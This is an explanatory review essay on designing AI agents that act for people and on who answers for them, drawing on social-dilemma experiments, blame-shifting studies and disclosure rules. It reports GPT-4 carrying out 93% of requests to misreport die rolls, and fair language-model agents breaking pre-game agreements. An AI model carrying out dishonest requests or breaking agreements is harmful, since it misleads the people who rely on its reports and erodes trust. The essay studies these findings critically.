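Language-model agents can talk to their partners, which the 2022 agents could not. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemma games with communication. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair ones got people to cooperate about as much as they did with other humans, so unconditional generosity was apparently not the best way to win cooperation. The fair agents sometimes broke agreements made before the game, as human participants did.

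People also seem to expect language models to reason well. In 2025, Barak and Costa-Gomes ran a paid laboratory experiment in which the same people played a multiplayer guessing game against both humans and language models. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Human Trust of AI Agents*, people chose significantly lower numbers against the models, largely because more people chose zero, the solution that game theory predicts. Players of the guessing game do not contribute to a common good, so the experiment does not test whether people would leave such contributions to language models.

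The closest test of language models in Terrucha's game had no human players. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play the same six-player version as in the 2022 experiment. They varied the risk, the instructions and the partners across 3,950 games. When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models gave roughly the fair share of 20 units at every level of risk above zero.

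Like the fixed agents in the compensation model, the AI models gave amounts that barely depended on what was at stake, but they did respond to their partners. Alongside five copies of xAI's Grok 4.20, which tended to give far more than its share, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 10.5 units. It held back even while the account was still short, which Huynh and colleagues describe as consistent with the compensation that Terrucha's model predicts. Two other models gave less mainly because they stopped once the group was safe. When people share a group with agents like these, the agents may compensate too.

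Groups that aimed exactly at the threshold could also easily fail if one member gave too little. Groups made up only of copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the threshold, but groups of five copies and one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually gave nothing in the last round. A human member could cover the missing 2 units by giving 4 instead of 2 in that round, but would have to predict the shortfall, since everyone contributes at the same time.

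## How should agents that act for people be designed, and who answers for them?

People who delegate may set up an agent badly, or use it to do something they would be reluctant to do themselves. Terrucha's research on mistakes supports making agents simple to choose. Research on dishonesty, including Köbis's, supports using instructions that spell out what the agent will do. A good design needs both, but an agent can be simple to choose without its instructions being explicit.

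### When the principal makes the mistake

*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) treats misalignment as an error by the person who delegates. The agents in its model carry out every instruction perfectly, but people sometimes give the wrong instruction. The model uses the six-player game at 90% risk and compares three kinds of mistake. Someone who plays in person can make a mistake in any round, for example by giving 0 instead of 2. Someone who programs an agent can get any of four settings wrong: the first contribution, and the responses to others giving 0, 2 or 4. Someone who picks one of five ready-made agents can pick the wrong one.

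Even if people are equally error-prone in all three cases, they do not have equally many chances to err. The table shows the probability of at least one mistake at an error rate of 10%, assuming that mistakes are independent:

| How people play | Chances to err | One person errs | Someone in a group of six errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 10 rounds | 65% | 99.8% |
| By programming an agent | 4 settings | 34% | 92% |
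| By picking a ready-made agent | 1 choice | 10% | 47% |

These figures count mistakes but don't measure the harm they cause. A slip affects one round, a wrong choice of agent can affect the whole game, and a wrong setting has no effect if the situation it covers never arises.

Slips are costly in this game because a fair group has no margin. Six players who give 2 in every round reach exactly 120, so one accidental 0 leaves them at 118 unless somebody gives extra. In the model, players who never contribute become much more common as soon as slips are possible, and the success rate drops quickly. Mistakes in delegation also lower the success rate, but more slowly at first. The main results are the error rates up to which delegation keeps its advantage over playing in person:

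| Type of delegation | More groups succeed | Groups contribute more | Most people choose to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming an agent | up to about 0.16 | up to about 0.10 | up to about 0.09 |
| Picking a ready-made agent | up to about 0.45 | up to about 0.18 | up to about 0.38 |

At an error rate of 0.3, for example, groups with ready-made agents succeed more often than groups that play in person, even though they contribute less. A designer who judged agents by how much they contribute would wrongly conclude that the groups playing in person were safer.

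Ready-made agents probably owe some of their advantage to which agents were on offer. When everyone else gives 2, the agent that always gives 2, the reciprocal agent and the compensatory agent all give 2 as well. So a person who wants one of these three but picks a wrong agent at random has an even chance of getting another that behaves identically. Picking the wrong agent would matter more if the agents all behaved differently.

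The model also assumes the same error rate for every type of mistake, because Terrucha and colleagues had no experimental evidence for choosing different ones. Filling in an unfamiliar table could easily be harder than giving 2 units when you mean to. The tables in the 2025 experiment were longer than the model's, with eight or 12 settings. At a 10% error rate, the chance of at least one mistake would be 57% with eight settings and 72% with 12, and the second figure is higher than the chance over ten rounds of play. This might help explain why delegation did so badly when players had five choices, but without data on how often people misprogram their agents, it is only a guess.

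Only five strategies compete in the model, and none of them corrects its own mistakes. Nobody can correct an agent during play, but people who play in person cannot make up for a slip either. This probably makes delegation look better than it is, since a real player who gave 0 by accident could give 4 in the next round. The model also assumes that imitators copy what successful people meant to do rather than what they did, which is hard outside a model.

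The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024), a research centre at Berkeley, infers from the model that people will increasingly favour delegation if reliable agents are available. There is reason to doubt this, because most of the 2022 participants did not want to delegate again, and they were more reluctant after picking a ready-made agent than after customising one. A sensible compromise might be to offer tested agents that users can adjust, and to show how each would behave in a few typical games before the user commits to it. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it.

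The model offers firmer support for leaving people free not to delegate. When programming errors are common, populations in which people can choose whether to delegate do better than those in which everyone must program an agent. Terrucha and colleagues call optional delegation "essential" in this case.

An agent that makes no mistakes can still make its group more likely to fail. If its principal wants to free-ride, an agent that gives nothing is perfectly aligned with that principal. This problem connects Terrucha's work to cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can help people and machines cooperate. Terrucha and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* article in which Dafoe and colleagues argue that machines must learn to find common ground. The agents in Terrucha's research do not learn, so any common ground has to come from the people who choose and program them. Whether those people look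 for it depends partly on who gets the blame when an agent behaves selfishly.

### Who gets the blame

People used human delegates to avoid responsibility long before they could use software. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, found that recipients got significantly less money, and often close to nothing, when people shared it through hired agents rather than directly.

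Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured who gets punished when a choice can be delegated. In groups of four, a decision-maker could give everyone 5 points or choose an unfair split, which gave 9 points each to the decision-maker and a second player and 1 point each to the other two. The decision-maker could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then spend 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the rest of the group.

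Decision-makers who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. Those who delegated to someone who then chose it lost only 1.31, while the delegate lost 3.96. Participants seem to have anticipated this, since 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. When people played repeatedly, delegation became more common, and punishers did not become harsher on those who delegated.

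In another version, participants could delegate only to a die, which produced the unfair split 40% of the time. When it did, they lost 2.98 points to punishment, about a third less than the 4.64 they lost for choosing the unfair split directly. Punishing a software delegate also achieves nothing, but unlike a die, it may be following its principal's instructions. It is reasonable to expect that a principal who programmed a selfish agent would be punished more than one who let an unpredictable system decide, though the experiment did not test this.

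The threat of punishment also made the fair split more common, raising it from 20% of groups to 61%. Software has no money of its own to lose, so a deterrent has to affect the people who make or use it.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested whether delegating to a machine protects people from punishment. The 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's bonus. For some, the delegate was another participant, and for others it was an equally accurate algorithm. The person affected could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to 4 euros.

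After a failure, people who had relied on a machine received 12.96 units on average, compared with 8.53 for people who had relied on their own work (*p* = 0.041). With a human delegate, the figures were 8.26 and 7.29, not a significant difference. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines can help people avoid punishment. But a direct comparison of the two differences, reconstructed from the published means and *p*-values, gives a *p*-value of about 0.2, so the experiment is weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects people from punishment better than delegating to a human does.

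Participants made little use of this possible protection. They delegated to the machine 56% of the time and to another person 46% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues nevertheless argue for rules that hold companies, and ultimately individuals, liable for harm that their artificial agents cause. They also describe the opposite danger, which Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", where a human operator takes the blame for an accident they could not control. The case for liability does not really depend on this experiment's result, because a machine cannot compensate anyone, regardless of whom people blame.

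### Instructions that leave room for cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that the way people instruct a machine makes a large difference to how honest they are. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for each point they reported, so exaggerating paid. Some reported the rolls themselves and others used a machine:

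| Who reported the rolls, and how | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | About 95% |
| A machine, using rules for what to report after each roll | About 75% |
| A machine, using training data the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, using a goal set between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

The results were similar in an experiment with 597 people, who had no choice about delegating, and in one with 801 people, who did. Köbis and colleagues think that people who instruct a machine through goals or training data can benefit from cheating without having to say how it should cheat. People who use rules have to specify the cheating themselves, but honesty still fell when they used them.

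Honesty is measured slightly differently in each row. Participants set the goal on a dial with seven positions, and only the "maximize accuracy" end counted as honest, so someone who turned it slightly towards profit counted as a partial cheat. This makes the 15% look somewhat worse than it is, but the researchers found the same overall pattern when they compared the reported rolls instead. The stakes were also tiny, since reporting a six every time earned 25 cents more than telling the truth.

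Written prompts produced about as much cheating as rules. By the participants' own account, around a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, and in the die-roll task people asked for no more of it from a language model than from a human. Compliance differed more. GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests for full cheating, while human agents carried out 42%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. Köbis and colleagues found that the best safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's prompt. General reminders about honesty worked less well on the newer models they tested. All of these models are now old, so their compliance rates may be a poor guide to current ones, but the findings about what people ask for may stay relevant longer.

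In Terrucha's published experiments, participants either picked an agent or set rules for it. Köbis and colleagues found less cheating when people gave an agent rules than when they gave it goals or training data, so people who simply tell an agent to save them money may be less prosocial than Terrucha's participants. Terrucha and Köbis's 2026 study is a better test of this because it varies how people control their agents.

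Offering people a menu of ready-made agents can reduce configuration errors but also make it easy to choose an agent that cheats. In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose agents after seeing how those agents had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In the 2022 collective-risk experiment, few people chose the agent that gave nothing, but at 90% risk a selfish agent was likely to cost its own principal money.

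Köbis and colleagues advise designers to avoid interfaces that let people who delegate a task claim ignorance of how the machine will interpret their instructions. They also recommend that people always have the option of doing the task themselves, perhaps as the default. In both experiments with language models, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future.

Designers could combine this advice with Terrucha's model by having an agent turn a broad goal into a short statement of what it intends to do, which the principal must approve. That would give people a chance to notice mistakes and make it harder for them to claim later that they didn't know. This proposal is an inference, however, and people might approve the statement without reading it.

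### Telling people that an agent is deciding

Disclosing that an AI is deciding for someone can make others less cooperative. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,905 people played games and another 647 tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. An early version of ChatGPT made some decisions for players, who kept the money it earned them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players cooperated 49% of the time when they knew ChatGPT was deciding for the other person, compared with 56% when the other person decided. In the Stag Hunt, the figures were 70% and 76%. Players who could not tell whether ChatGPT or the other person was deciding behaved as if they were dealing with a person, although they expected others to delegate.

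ChatGPT always cooperated in both games. In the Stag Hunt, a player whose partner is certain to cooperate earns 8 by cooperating and only 5 by defecting, so distrust cost both sides money. Telling players how the agent behaves might have helped there, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it would have shown them that they could exploit the agent by defecting and earn 8 instead of 5. What to disclose therefore seems to depend on the situation.

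Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. Dvorak and colleagues argue that transparency alone may have unintended consequences, and that it needs support from measures that build trust, such as rigorous independent testing.

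Their experiment is a weak argument for secrecy, though. People played each game without learning the results, so they couldn't discover that ChatGPT was cooperative. In Mutzner and colleagues' repeated game, labelling a group member as an AI did not change contributions. Secrecy may not preserve trust for long either, since Atella-Suri and Kube found that people gave less when others might consult AI.

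Accountability is also a reason for disclosure, regardless of how disclosure affects cooperation. When Dvorak and colleagues showed the 647 raters pairs of decisions without explanations, the raters could not reliably pick out ChatGPT's in four of the five games. People cannot hold anyone to account for an agent they do not know about. They would also need to know whom the agent acts for, so a notice that only identifies it as an AI would not be enough.

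### What Terrucha says about governance

In the thesis abstract that VUB published, Terrucha calls for controlled deployment but does not say who should control it or how. On her profile page, she says she is running experiments to find out "which design and accountability mechanisms produce fairer outcomes". She has not yet recommended a particular system.

Lenaerts, Terrucha's former supervisor, has made stronger public statements. In VUB's press summary of the 2025 experiment, he says that people must keep taking responsibility both for decisions and for building the systems that make them. He calls it "a dangerous illusion" to think that people can hand everything over to technology without investing themselves. He is mainly referring to the effort people put into programming their delegates, and he does not propose a rule for legal liability.

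The research suggests a rough division of responsibility, although this is an inference and not a proposal from Terrucha or Lenaerts. Principals could answer for the instructions they give, and companies for misleading interfaces and for agents that depart from those instructions. This would require a record of what each principal asked for. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. That evidence would be a better basis for blame than people's impressions, since many people in the failed hybrid groups of 2022 wrongly thought the agents had contributed less. The record would have to be specific, because if it contained only an instruction to maximise profit, nobody could tell whether the principal had expected the agent to cheat.
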